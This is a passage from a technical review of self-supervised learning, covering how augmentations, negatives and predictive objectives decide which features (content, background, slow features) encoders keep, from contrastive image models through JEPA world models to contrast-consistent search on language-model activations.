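von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, worked out when such a list is enough. They call the factors that augmentations never change "content", and the factors that augmentations may change "style". Their theorem for ordinary encoders assumes the following:

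- The image is a smooth, invertible function of content and style, and the inverse is smooth too.
- Content and style have a smooth joint density that is positive almost everywhere. They may depend on each other.
- Augmentations leave content exactly as it was. Every style variable has some chance of changing, though not necessarily on its own, and its new value can fall anywhere in some neighbourhood of the old one.
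- The encoder outputs as many numbers as there are content variables.

The training objective is the average squared difference between the outputs for matched images, minus the entropy of the outputs, which measures how evenly they spread. InfoNCE approaches this objective as the number of negatives grows. With unlimited data, every encoder that minimises the objective outputs an invertible function of the content, so its outputs hold all the information about content and nothing else.

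An encoder that ignores style and spreads its outputs evenly achieves the lowest possible loss. Any other encoder with the same loss must therefore also spread its outputs evenly and give matched images identical outputs. Its outputs cannot depend on style, because some style changes would then give matched images different outputs. It must also keep all of the content, since dropping any would prevent its outputs from spreading evenly.

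The earlier example of brightness and size shows how this gets around the impossibility theorem. The mixtures *u*₁ and *u*₂ (the sum and difference of brightness *z*₁ and size *z*₂, each divided by √2) fitted the photographs just as well as brightness and size did. Suppose an augmentation darkens a bright, large object, so that *z*₁ falls from 1 to −1. Then *u*₁ falls from 1.41 to 0 and *u*₂ from 0 to −1.41. Both mixtures change and only size stays the same, so a learner that keeps what matched images share has to keep size. If there were several content factors, there would be no guarantee that the learner separates them from one another.

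The theorem requires only slight changes in style, but Van Assel and colleagues' linear joint-embedding model dropped brightness only when augmentations added a quarter of its variance. The results differ because their augmentations also changed shape slightly. If shape had stayed unchanged, any change in brightness would have been enough for their model to drop it.

### When style depends on content or never changes

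Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested the theorem on synthetic data with five content and five style variables. They measured how much of the variance in each group a regression could predict from the learned latent variables. When all the variables were independent, it predicted 100% of the variance in content and 7% in style. Correlations within each group raised the style figure to 37%. When style also depended on content, the style figure rose to 80%, and the content figure was 99%.

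The last case does not contradict the theorem. Even an encoder that keeps only content retains information about any nuisance that can be predicted from content, and augmentation cannot remove that information. If camels nearly always stand on sand, for example, one can guess the background from a representation of the animal alone.

A nuisance that no augmentation changes counts as content. If the designer of a medical model forgets to vary the tint that each scanner adds, both copies of an image have the same tint, and the theorem implies that the best encoder will keep it.

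Changing an image also differs from changing one of the factors that produced it. To measure the difference, von Kügelgen and colleagues rendered scenes with seven classes of object and known positions, rotations and colours. The table shows how well probes could recover some of these from SimCLR's latent variables. A perfect score is 1, and guessing the class would score 0.14.

| Augmentations | Object class | Background colour | Object position |
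|---|---|---|---|
| Small crops | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Colour changes | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.61 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.69 |

When cropping was the only augmentation, the network encoded the background colour perfectly but didn't encode the class at all. This supports the explanation that Chen, Kornblith and colleagues suggested for photographs.

None of these augmentations changes the class, so the theorem predicts a perfect score for class in every row. When the researchers changed factors inside the renderer instead of editing the finished images, the score for class was 1.00 every time. They suggest that image edits break the theorem's assumptions by changing several factors at once and adding kinds of variation absent from the original scenes. The combination of crops and colour changes also left the object's position fairly easy to predict, although cropping moves the object around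 the frame.

### How a few shared bits suppress the image

The theorem describes the best possible encoder given unlimited data. In practice, a network can match copies using one shared feature and fail to learn the others. Researchers call this feature suppression. Chen, Luo and Li studied it by placing competing features in the same images.

One experiment used canvases with two handwritten digits, one always 20 pixels wide and the other enlarged. Linear probes were then tested on identifying the small digit on its own. An untrained network scored about 17%.

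| Width of the other digit | Supervised | SimCLR, τ = 0.05 | SimCLR, τ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 99.1% | 97.8% | 98.7% |
| 50 pixels | 99.2% | 96.5% | 87.5% |
| 60 pixels | 99.1% | 88.5% | 24.9% |
| 80 pixels | 99.0% | 39.9% | 20.3% |

SimCLR worked well with eight digits of equal size but failed with two digits when one was much larger than the other, so having several objects was not in itself the problem.

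In a second experiment, they added a handwritten digit to every ImageNet photograph. As they increased the number of different digit images, SimCLR's latent variables became more useful for identifying digits and less useful for identifying objects. This hardly affected supervised training on the object labels.

In their third experiment, Chen, Luo and Li measured how much shared information it takes to make a network ignore everything else. They gave each image a random number, wrote it in binary, and added each bit as an extra channel next to red, green and blue. Augmentation changed the colours but not the extra channels, so both copies of an image had the same bits. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 15 bits were enough for the network to ignore the photograph completely. Changing the batch size or the contrastive loss did not prevent this.

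Counting the possible codes suggests why so few bits are enough. Ten bits give 1,024 codes, so in a batch of 1,024 images, each image shares its code with about one other on average. With 15 bits, the average falls to 0.03. The network can then find nearly every match from the bits alone, so learning about the photograph would hardly lower the loss. A larger batch contains more images with the same code, but each extra bit doubles the batch size needed to keep that number the same. Chen, Luo and Li estimate that 30 bits would require more than a billion images per batch.

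The same bits had little effect on a VAE trained on handwritten digits. A VAE has to reconstruct the digit, and random bits contain no information about it. Removing the negatives does not solve the problem, since BYOL, which uses none, also showed suppression in a preliminary test.

### Harder negatives trade one feature for another

*Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (Robinson, Sun and colleagues, 2021) proved that, for any feature, some encoders with the lowest possible InfoNCE loss distinguish its values and others suppress it. Suppression is therefore not simply a failure of optimisation. The proof assumes unlimited negatives and independent features, each spread evenly over a sphere. For example, an encoder that outputs only colour can minimise the loss because it can give matched copies identical outputs and spread all its outputs evenly.

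They then trained 33 SimCLR networks with different settings on images that varied in colour, shape and texture. Networks with a lower loss tended to make fewer errors on colour but more on shape and texture. A designer who chose the network with the lowest loss would therefore tend to get one that was worse at shape.

Robinson and colleagues made the matching harder, either by lowering the temperature or by choosing negatives that were already similar to the input. With easy matching, the networks encoded colour well and the other features poorly. With hard matching, they encoded shape and texture better but colour worse. A second theorem explains the trade-off. If all the negatives have the same colour as the input, colour cannot help to find the match, and an encoder that minimises the loss suppresses colour. Some video methods use this effect deliberately, drawing negatives from the same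 video so that the background cannot help to find the match.

Their remedy, implicit feature modification, makes matching harder without fixing any one feature. It edits the latent variables directly, lowering the matched copy's similarity by a small amount ε and raising each negative's by the same amount. In the earlier example with τ = 0.2, setting ε to 0.1 changes the similarities from 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, and the loss rises from 0.14 to 0.35. The network can lower this loss by finding further differences between the photographs. Training uses the average of the ordinary and modified losses, which also encourages the network to keep the features it already uses.

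On the images of coloured shapes, the method improved colour, shape and texture together at all three temperatures tested. The gains on real images were smaller. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy rose from 80.4% to 81.1%. On lung scans, the share of variance explained in one measure of breathing capacity rose from 0.566 to 0.615, but some of the improvements on other clinical measures were not statistically significant. Like the lens that Minderer and colleagues trained to edit images, the method targets whatever the network learns easily, whether or not the designer wants it.

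### Why training finds the easy features

Robinson and colleagues showed that the loss allows both good and bad solutions, but not which one training will find. Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) addressed that question for linear models in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*. They analysed the solution with the smallest weights, since gradient descent tends to favour simple solutions, and proved that this solution suppresses the object's class in two situations.

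When the encoder has too few outputs to hold every feature, the solution with the smallest weights keeps the features with the most variance, much as a linear autoencoder does. If the class has less variance than the background, the encoder drops the class, even though another solution with the same loss would keep it. In simulations, gradient descent behaved as predicted, and the class feature faded once an irrelevant feature had more variance.

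More outputs should help here. The researchers trained SimCLR-style networks on CIFAR-100 with one shared random bit added. Accuracy on the broad classes rose from 23.5% for the narrowest network to 57.4% for the widest. Widening a network increases its general capacity as well as its number of outputs, so this result alone cannot show how much of the gain came from reduced suppression.

In the second situation, the augmentations slightly disturb the class but do not change irrelevant features such as the background. Those features vary so much that nearly every image has its own. The background then identifies each photograph more reliably than the object does, and the solution with the smallest weights suppresses the class however many outputs the encoder has. The designer's remaining options are to find an augmentation that disrupts the background or to add some labels. In a test on handwritten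 digits with shared random bits, adding a supervised term to the loss raised accuracy from 61.2% to 79.4%.

The proofs cover linear models. It is still unknown whether gradient descent generally reaches the solution with the smallest weights for this type of loss.

### Subgroups and resampling

The random bits were unrelated to the content of the images, but in many real datasets the nuisance correlates with the intended structure, as the background does with the type of bird in Waterbirds. Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Views Can Be Deceiving*, examined five datasets of this kind, mostly using SimSiam, a self-supervised method without negatives.

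They trained probes on balanced data, in which the nuisance did not predict the class. Such probes had recovered the vehicles in Shi and colleagues' experiment, but here their accuracy on the worst group was only 48.3% on Waterbirds and 42.3% on MetaShift, a set of photographs in which objects appear in different contexts. The representation was therefore at fault, not only the probe.

A standard remedy in supervised learning is to resample the training data so that rare combinations, such as water birds on land, appear more often. Hamidieh and colleagues tried this during self-supervised training. The table shows the change in worst-group accuracy, in percentage points, after they matched the balance of the validation data, removed examples from large groups, or repeated examples from small ones.

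| Dataset | No resampling | Matched balance | Large groups reduced | Small groups repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 77.5% | −1.7 | +0.3 | +4.1 |
| Coloured MNIST | 75.4% | −8.7 | −10.6 | −5.3 |
| MetaShift | 42.3% | −3.8 | +3.9 | +2.7 |
| Spurious CIFAR-10 | 43.4% | −8.3 | −14.4 | −19.4 |
| Waterbirds | 48.3% | +3.0 | +0.5 | −0.3 |

No strategy helped consistently, and some did a lot of harm. Having fewer images cannot fully explain the harm, because repeating images from small groups removes none and caused the largest drop.

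Hamidieh and colleagues attribute the problem to the augmentations. Cropping a photograph of a water bird can remove most of the bird and leave the water, which makes the picture resemble a land bird on water. To measure this, they trained classifiers to tell pairs of groups apart and tested them on augmented images. On Waterbirds, the error rate was 25.3% when the groups differed only in bird type and 11.2% when they differed only in background. The difference had the same sign on all four datasets they measured, though it was small on MetaShift (16.3% against 13.6%). Resampling changes how often each group appears but doesn't stop crops from removing the bird.

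Their remedy, LateTVG, changes the encoder for one of the two copies. One copy passes through the normal encoder and the other through a version with the smallest weights in its last layers set to zero, and training makes the outputs match. This training needs no group labels. With SimSiam, worst-group accuracy rose from 48.3% to 56.3% on Waterbirds and from 42.3% to 79.6% on MetaShift. With SimCLR, the gain on MetaShift was smaller, from 45.5% to 59.3%. These results are for the best settings tried.

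It is less clear why the method works. The researchers suggest that removing small weights mainly affects what the network has learned about rare groups, so training has to emphasize those groups more. When they repeated the error-rate test on the latent variables for Waterbirds, the confusion between different birds on the same background barely changed (44.9% before and 44.6% after).

### Separating content from style

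A designer can try to store style separately instead of discarding it. In *Disentangling Content from Style to Overcome Shortcut Learning*, Fu, Dong and Meng (2025) first tracked a masked autoencoder as it trained on ordinary photographs. Its accuracy on those photographs kept rising, but its accuracy on versions repainted in the style of other pictures peaked partway through training and then fell. This suggests that the model relied increasingly on texture.

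Simply training on repainted pictures did not solve the problem. A model that has to reconstruct a repainted picture can do well by copying its texture. Fu and colleagues therefore combined matching with reconstruction:

1. Repaint each photograph at random during training, by giving its internal features the mean and variance of those from another picture.
2. Train the encoder to give the original and the repainted version the same output.
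3. Average the two outputs to find a shared direction, and call the part of an output along that direction content. The part at right angles to it is style.
4. Train a decoder to reconstruct both versions of the photograph from the visible patches of the original, together with the matching style.

For example, if the shared direction is (1, 0), an output of (2, 1) has content (2, 0) and style (0, 1). The main experiments used two shared directions. Fu and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on benchmarks designed to reveal shortcuts, but their method takes 40% more computing time than a masked autoencoder.

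Two parts at right angles can still be correlated, so the geometry alone does not guarantee a clean separation. The repainting also determines what the method treats as style, so it is another way of specifying by hand what to ignore. It can teach the model to ignore colour and texture, but not a misleading object in the background.

### Whether large vision models still need hand-chosen augmentations

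Large models trained on enough data can work well with far fewer augmentations. In *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning*, Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues (2024) retrained DINOv2, a successor to DINO, with cropping, without resizing, as the only augmentation. Given a large enough training set, the model matched the best results of the time. They warn that experiments with less computing power can lead to very different conclusions, so the large effect of colour changes on SimCLR may not apply to models trained at this scale.

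Cropping is still a human design choice. *Training-free Detection of AI-generated images via Cropping Robustness* (2025) describes random cropping and resizing as a core part of DINOv2's usual training and a standard technique in self-supervised learning. Masked autoencoders and I-JEPA work without colour changes and similar augmentations, but their designers choose which parts of the image to hide.

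A large model trained only with crops may also have the capacity to encode colour and lighting along with the objects, which is harmless for many uses. But if a designer needs a representation that excludes a particular nuisance, the matched images still have to differ in that nuisance, because scale alone does not train the model to discard it.

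## Predicting the future when the background never changes

Video provides matched inputs without augmentation, because each frame can be paired with the one that follows it. A joint-embedding predictive model (JEPA) learns from these pairs by encoding the current frame and using a second network, the predictor, to estimate the latent variables of the next. When the recordings come from a robot or a game, the predictor usually receives the agent's action as well, so a planner can use the model, called a world model, to compare the likely results of different actions.

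With encoder *f*, predictor *g* and consecutive observations *x*ₜ and *x*ₜ₊₁, the training loss is

average of ‖*g*(*f*(*x*ₜ)) − *f*(*x*ₜ₊₁)‖² + λ*R*,

where *R* is a regulariser and λ sets its weight. *R* keeps the latent variables varied across the training data, so that the encoder cannot give every frame the same ones. One regulariser, VICReg, requires a minimum variance for each latent variable and penalises correlations between them. Another, SIGReg, pushes their joint distribution towards a standard normal. Contrastive versions use InfoNCE, whose negatives serve the same purpose.

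But variation between recordings satisfies *R* just as well as variation within them. Suppose the encoder can keep one number, scaled to have variance 1 across all recordings, and the predictor has no information about actions. If a feature's values in consecutive frames have correlation *r*, the best linear prediction has an average squared error of 1 − *r*².

| What the one number holds | Correlation between frames | Prediction error |
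|---|---|---|
| Noise that changes in every frame | 0 | 1 |
| Position of a moving object | 0.9 | 0.19 |
| Background fixed within each recording | 1 | 0 |

The learner therefore takes the slow-feature shortcut and keeps the background. A feature's scale makes no difference to latent prediction, so dust on the lens can provide this shortcut as well as a bright wall can, provided the dust stays put during a recording and differs between recordings. Collecting more recordings doesn't help, because each one has its own background, which is just as easy to predict.

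### The case for slow features

Researchers once sought slow features deliberately. When an animal moves its head, the light reaching each part of its eye changes immediately, while the animal's position in the room hardly changes. *Slowness and Sparseness Lead to Place, Head-Direction, and Spatial-View Cells* cites this difference in speed as the reason for extracting slowly varying features from raw sensory signals. Wiskott (2003) traces the idea to work by Hinton in 1989 and Földiák in 1991.

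Wiskott and Sejnowski (2002), in *Slow feature analysis*, turned the idea into an algorithm that finds the slowest outputs within a chosen family of functions. The summary *Slow Feature Analysis (SFA)* describes the algorithm as minimising the average of (d*y*/d*t*)² for each output *y*, while requiring every output to have mean 0 and variance 1 and to be uncorrelated with the others. Without these conditions the best output would be a constant, and *Modeling place field activity with hierarchical slow feature analysis* points out that a constant carries no information.

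For example, the wave √2 sin(ω*t*) has variance 1, and the average square of its derivative is ω², so halving its frequency divides this score by four. In a single recording, a fixed background is constant, so the variance condition excludes it. But if the training data contain many recordings with different backgrounds, the background meets the variance condition and still has a derivative of zero within each recording, which gives it the best possible score, zero.

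Slow feature analysis worked well when the changes to be ignored were fast. Wiskott and Sejnowski trained one network on simple one-dimensional objects, and it learned to ignore their position, size, rotation or contrast, depending on which of these varied in the training sequences. It was less successful at ignoring illumination, or several factors at once.

### A dot on a noisy background

*Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (Sobal and colleagues, 2022) tested the shortcut in JEPA models. The videos showed a blurred dot moving around a square. Each had 17 frames of 28 by 28 pixels, and the predictor received the dot's displacement at every step. The researchers added either random pixel noise or a photograph as a background, which either changed in every frame or stayed fixed throughout a video but differed between videos. After training the models on a million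 videos, they used a linear probe to try to recover the dot's position.

All the methods worked with a changing background, but both JEPA versions (VICReg and SimCLR) failed with a fixed one, even after the researchers tuned the settings separately for every type and level of noise. A model trained by reconstruction still found the dot when the fixed background was up to 1.5 times as bright.

Sobal and colleagues also described a solution that explains the failure. If the encoder copies fixed, normally distributed noise into its latent variables and the predictor repeats its input, the prediction error is zero. If the noise is strong enough, the latent variables also vary enough and are uncorrelated, so every part of the VICReg loss is zero.

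A second experiment used three dots in separate colour channels. The first moved according to known actions, the second moved at random, and the third stayed still within each video but had a different position in each one. The table gives the probe's root mean squared error, where the square has sides of length 1.

| Method | Controlled dot | Random dot | Stationary dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA with VICReg | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.066 |
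| JEPA with SimCLR | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| Inverse dynamics | 0.035 | 0.298 | 0.272 |
| Reconstruction | 0.021 | 0.182 | 0.026 |
| Supervised | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| Untrained network | 0.235 | 0.278 | 0.265 |

The VICReg model located the stationary dot well but was worse than an untrained network on the controlled one. The inverse-dynamics model, which has to work out the action from two consecutive frames, did the reverse. No method could follow the random dot closely, because the probe read predictions made from the first frame alone.

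The loss does not fully explain why the controlled dot disappeared, because the action determines how far that dot moves and a model could therefore predict its position almost exactly. Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) prove in *H-JEPA* that any feature whose next value follows from the latent variables and the action can reach zero prediction error, just as a fixed background can. Training then determines which of these solutions the model finds, and in their experiments the model found the background.

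Sobal and colleagues suggest that a model trained on dashcam videos might similarly track the clouds instead of the traffic. They considered training on the differences between frames, but this would discard backgrounds that matter and could leave some fixed noise.

### Noise with an adjustable timescale

Real nuisances range from flicker to permanent dirt on a lens. Gulati and Nemenman (2026), in *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, covered this range by adding noise with an adjustable timescale. If η is the noise at one pixel, measured from its mean, then

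ηₜ = αηₜ₋₁ + √(1 − α²) ξₜ,

where ξₜ is a fresh random value and α lies between 0 and 1. The square root keeps the variance of the noise the same for every α. The video frame is the clean frame plus σ times the noise, so σ sets the strength.

With α = 0, the noise is new in every frame. With α = 1, it is a fixed pattern that differs only between recordings ("trajectories"). In between, the noise has a correlation time of τ = −1/ln α frames, which is about 9.5 frames for α = 0.9.

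They tested two quite different systems:

- The first was the moving dot of Sobal and colleagues, with the SimCLR version of the JEPA. It encodes one frame at a time into 512 latent variables and receives the actions.
- The second used real videos of a swinging pendulum, 1,000 for training and 200 for testing, with 60 frames each. Its model, DySIB, encodes two frames at a time into as few as two latent variables and predicts the next two frames' latent variables without any actions.

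Both models use InfoNCE and normally take their negatives from other trajectories at the same time step. When the noise changed in every frame, the error in recovering the dot's position or the pendulum's angle stayed close to that of a supervised network. When the noise was fixed, the error rose towards that of random guessing as the noise became stronger.

The failure is visible in the pendulum model's two latent variables. Without added noise, they form a ring, and position around the ring corresponds to the pendulum's angle. Fixed noise breaks the ring into separate clusters, one for each trajectory.

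### Negatives from the same trajectory

Gulati and Nemenman then changed only the negatives, drawing them from other frames of the same trajectory, as some earlier video methods had done.

Suppose a batch contains 8 trajectories (the dot experiments used 64 to 512). For each prediction, the candidates are the correct next frame and the frames at the same time step in the other 7 trajectories. A model that guesses uniformly gives each candidate a probability of 1/8, so its loss is ln 8 ≈ 2.08.

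Now suppose the encoder stores only the background. The correct frame has the same background as the prediction, so their similarity is 1. Let the other backgrounds have similarity 0, and let the temperature be 0.2. The loss is then

ln(1 + 7e⁰/e⁵) = ln(1 + 7/148.4) = 0.05.

The encoder has almost solved the task without locating the dot. If the 17 candidates are instead frames of one trajectory, they all have the same background, so this encoder gives them all the same similarity to the prediction. Each gets a probability of 1/17 and the loss is ln 17 = 2.83 at any temperature, so storing the background no longer lowers the loss.

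Storing the dot's position does lower the loss. Suppose the correct frame has similarity 1, the frames just before and after it have 0.8 because the dot has hardly moved, and the other 14 have 0.2. The loss then falls to 0.69.

The change worked on both systems. With fixed noise, the errors now followed those of the supervised networks at every noise strength tested, and the pendulum's latent variables formed a ring again. The change can also reduce computation. With 256 trajectories of 17 frames, a batch requires about 74,000 comparisons within trajectories, compared with 1.1 million across them. A typical training run took 120 seconds instead of 200.

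For each noise condition, the dot results come from the best of 50 combinations of settings, chosen by probe error, which requires labels. The five best combinations supported the same conclusions.

### What negatives from the same trajectory cannot fix

A failure remains when the noise changes over about the length of the trajectory. Such noise is still fairly easy to predict from one frame to the next, but it changes enough over 17 frames to help tell the frames apart. In the dot experiments, the error peaked when τ was close to 17 frames. The peak was barely noticeable for σ up to about 2, even though the noise already makes the dot hard to see at 1.5.

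Longer trajectories reduced the peak but never removed it. When the negatives came from other trajectories, extra length didn't help at all, because the fixed noise remained just as useful for finding the match.

Each trajectory must also cover enough of the system's possible states. If the dot barely moves during a video, its position cannot distinguish the frames, however many there are. The simulated dot moves around by design, but real recordings may not vary as much. If a pendulum completes more than one swing, it returns to earlier states, and the loss then pushes apart frames that show the same state. Gulati and Nemenman therefore recommend limiting periodic trajectories to one period.

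The method discards everything that stays fixed during a trajectory, whether or not it is a nuisance. It would give the encoder no reason to record the stationary dot in the three-dot experiment, or the position of a wall that a robot must avoid. It also needs a contrastive loss. VICReg and SIGReg have no negatives, and it is still unknown whether a similar change would help them.

### Do these models select single features or sets?

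In the slow-feature account, each feature is judged by how well its past predicts its future. *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (Pendharkar, 2026) applied the same reasoning to a feature that is unpredictable but important. It used small images with a patch that was randomly light or dark in each frame, over a background that moved predictably. An agent earned a reward only if its action matched the patch.

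The JEPA's latent variables revealed the state of the patch with 51% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Increasing the number of latent variables from 16 to 1,024 raised the accuracy only to 56%. The latent variables still described the background in detail, so the model had not collapsed. A reconstruction model preserved the patch perfectly, along with everything else.

Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026) argue in *Predictive Closure* that judging features one at a time misses how they predict one another. A traffic light may change unpredictably, but its current colour helps predict whether a waiting cyclist will move. A model that has to predict the cyclist therefore benefits from storing the light's colour.

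They prove that, under certain assumptions, the best encoder stores the set of features

*S*\* = arg max *I*(*Y*ₜ(*S*); *Y*ₜ₊₁(*S*)).

Here *Y*ₜ(*S*) is the joint value of the features in set *S* at time *t*, and *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The maximum runs over the sets that exactly fill the capacity of the latent variables. Levy and colleagues call the set that attains the maximum the predictive closure.

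Suppose the latent variables can hold two bits. The light is red or green at random in each frame, and the cyclist moves in the next frame exactly when the light is green now. Two shop signs each have an 80% chance of staying as they are, on or off, from one frame to the next. The table shows how much information, in bits, each choice of what to store holds about its own future.

| Features stored | Judged separately | Judged as a set |
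|---|---|---|
| Light and cyclist | 0 + 0 | 1 |
| Two shop signs | 0.28 + 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Two fixed background features | 1 + 1 | 2 |

Neither the light nor the cyclist can be predicted from its own past, so a ranking of single features would put them last. As a pair they rank above the shop signs, because the light's current colour determines the cyclist's next move. But they still rank below the fixed background, which has enough information about its own future to fill the latent variables' capacity. Predictive closure therefore explains how a learner can keep a feature that is unpredictable on its own, but it does not remove the slow-feature shortcut.

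The same choice can be written as minimising a sum of two costs:

*H*(*Y*ₜ₊₁(*S*) | *X*ₜ) + *I*(*X*ₜ; *Y*ₜ₊₁(*S*) | *Y*ₜ(*S*)).

The first term is the uncertainty about the set's next values that remains given the whole current observation *X*ₜ. The second is the information the whole observation gives about those values beyond what the set gives. For the light and cyclist, the first term is 1 bit, from the light's next colour, and the second is 0. If a shop sign replaces the light in the set, the first term is 0.72 bits, from the sign, and the second is 1 bit, because the cyclist now depends on something outside the set. The total is then 1.72 bits.

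The two accounts agree when features evolve independently and take up equal room. They also agree about Pendharkar's patch, which predicted nothing else in the images. In *MotionJEPA* (2026), a model of the game Pong stored the slowly changing score but not the fast-moving ball. Levy and colleagues offer a similar explanation for this result, that the score is almost certain to be the same one time step later. Over longer steps, the model might store different information.

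### Testing predictive closure

Levy and colleagues tested their account on synthetic sequences made from small photographs, using models with only three latent variables so that features had to compete for capacity. They usually trained each model three times.

The first test placed a red or green light beside two photographs. In each step, one photograph stayed and a new one replaced the other. The light's next colour was always random, but the researchers varied how reliably its current colour predicted which photograph would be replaced, from 50% to 100%. The more reliable this signal was, the more accurately a probe could read the light's colour from the latent variables. This is the clearest evidence against ranking features separately, because the light was equally unpredictable throughout.

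The second test used two pairs of photographs, A with B and C with D. A photograph could move to its partner's position in the next frame, or a new one could appear. B always moved to A's position, A moved to B's 60% of the time, and D moved to C's 90% of the time. The researchers varied only how often C moved to D's position, from 60% to 100%. The models represented A and B better at the low end of this range and C and D better at the high end, although nothing about A and B had changed.

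In the third test, the competing group grew from 2 photographs to 16, while its average chance of moving to the next position stayed the same. Probes identified the group's photographs less accurately each time it grew. With 16 photographs, the models represented A and B better in all three runs, presumably because the larger group no longer fitted. With a weaker regulariser, this reversal appeared in only one of three runs. The photographs' size and layout also changed as the group grew, which could have affected the result.

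The proof assumes that every encoder matches the regulariser's target distribution exactly and that prediction errors are normally distributed, with the same variance in every direction. Without the second assumption, lowering the loss raises only a lower bound on the information. The experiments support the direction of the predicted effects, but the size of these effects in large models trained on natural video is unknown.

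### Steering one feature through another

If the model selects whole sets, a designer can strengthen one feature by targeting another in the same set. Levy and colleagues added an auxiliary loss that rewarded reconstructing a coarse version of photograph C from the latent variables. At the largest loss weight, probes detected D almost as accurately as C, although the model never had to reconstruct D. The representation of A and B became weaker. These results come from one training run per setting, and increasing the weight did not always increase the effect.

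This could help when a designer cannot write a loss for the intended feature but can measure a related one. For example, an object's velocity determines where it will be next, so rewarding the model for storing velocity should encourage it to store position too. Because features compete for room, the designer has to check every feature the later task needs.

A second method gives the predictor side information, an extra input that it does not have to predict. When the predictor received photograph C directly, the representation of D improved if C moved to D's position at least 75% of the time, but worsened at 60%. The representation of A improved, while that of B usually declined. Predictive closure doesn't explain this difference, since by that criterion A and B are valuable only as a pair. The side information also came through an additional encoder, so these models had more capacity than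 the ones without it.

An agent's actions are also side information. On this view, giving them to the predictor should favour features the agent can affect, although Levy and colleagues did not test real actions. In the moving-dot example, the model received every action and still stored the background, so providing actions may not be enough.

### Predicting the action

An inverse-dynamics term makes the model recover the action instead of only receiving it. A small network *I* reads the latent variables *z*ₜ and *z*ₜ₊₁ of two consecutive observations and estimates the action *a*ₜ between them. The extra loss is the average of

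‖*I*(*z*ₜ, *z*ₜ₊₁) − *a*ₜ‖² / *d*,

where *d* is the number of values that describe an action. Zhang and colleagues used this term in H-JEPA, a stack of JEPA models in which each level predicts further ahead than the one below.

They also proved that a better regulariser of the usual kind could not replace it. VICReg, SIGReg and similar methods measure how the latent variables are distributed over the whole dataset. If backgrounds vary continuously between recordings, an encoder can map them to any distribution the regulariser requires and still predict perfectly. Only a loss that compares latent variables over time can rule out this solution.

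The inverse-dynamics term penalizes an encoder that stores only the background. Suppose each action value has variance 1 and cannot be predicted from the scene. Such an encoder gives *I* the same input at every step, so the best estimate is the average action, and the loss is 1. With a weight of 50, the term adds 50 to the total loss, regardless of batch size.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on DROID, a collection of real robot videos in which the scene, lighting and objects change between recordings. They scored each plan by how closely the robot's path would follow an expert's. A perfect match scores 100%, staying still scores 0%, and a worse path scores below 0%. In one set of single-level models, the score after training was −81% without the inverse-dynamics term and 31% with it. The model without the term had almost stopped using the actions, since replacing them with those from another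 recording hardly changed its predictions.

The term was unnecessary in their simulated tasks, where the camera and background stay the same. Storing a background that never changes cannot produce the variation that the regulariser requires.

Inverse dynamics also did not replace the regulariser, SIGReg. Without SIGReg, the latent variables on DROID used at most about 14 of 384 directions, and the plans were worse than staying still. With SIGReg alone, they used many directions but the plans were still poor, so rich latent variables can still encode mostly the wrong things.

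Zhang and colleagues tried an alternative that needs no record of the actions. They rewarded the latent variables for changing between frames. This kept the predictor from repeating its input, but the best of three settings scored only 2%. The reward applies to any change, including random movement unrelated to the robot.

### Distractors that remain

The inverse-dynamics term rewards storing what the action affects, but it does not penalise storing anything else. If a person walks behind the robot, an encoder can record both the arm and the person without raising this part of the loss. The prediction error discourages storing the person's unpredictable movements, but not the regular motion of a clock or fan. Zhang and colleagues note that their theory cannot distinguish such an object from the background.

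Distractors can also make the term fail altogether. *CF-JEPA* (2026) added visual distractors to several control tasks to test a world model that relies on inverse dynamics. The model was more robust than one without the term, but its latent variables collapsed on Reacher, where a thin arm fills little of the image. A model that separates controllable factors from the rest did not collapse in any test. *MotionJEPA* instead adds an objective based on the difference between images. Combining this objective with inverse dynamics consistently improved planning on tasks with a fixed wood-grain background.

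Inverse dynamics also gives no reason to keep useful features that the agent cannot affect. It lost the stationary dot in the three-dot experiment, and when Pendharkar trained it with random actions, the rewarded patch could be read out with only 52% accuracy. With reward labels on every transition, the patch could be read out perfectly, and with labels on just 2% of transitions, accuracy was still 77%. The labels kept the features that determined the reward and left out irrelevant ones, whether or not the agent could control them.

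## Finding a language model's knowledge and concepts without labels

Researchers have also trained unsupervised learners on a language model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes as the model processes a text. A language model may output a common misconception even though its activations contain the information needed to answer correctly. People can label only what they know, which may differ from the information in the activations, so a method without labels is attractive. Contrast-consistent search looks for a direction in the activations that tracks truth, while a sparse autoencoder is meant to list all the concepts in them.

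### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS) to answer yes-or-no questions from activations alone:

1. Write each question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (*x*⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (*x*⁻).
2. Run both texts through the language model and record the activations at the end of each.
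3. Normalise the activations by subtracting the average of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and the average of all the "No" texts from each "No" text.
4. Train a linear probe that turns each activation into a probability *p* that the text is true.
5. Answer the question by averaging *p*(*x*⁺) and 1 − *p*(*x*⁻).

The probe trains without labels, using this loss for each pair:

(*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻)))² + min(*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻))².

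The first term rewards consistency, since the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. A probe could satisfy this term by always outputting 0.5, so the second term rewards confidence.

| *p*(*x*⁺) | *p*(*x*⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

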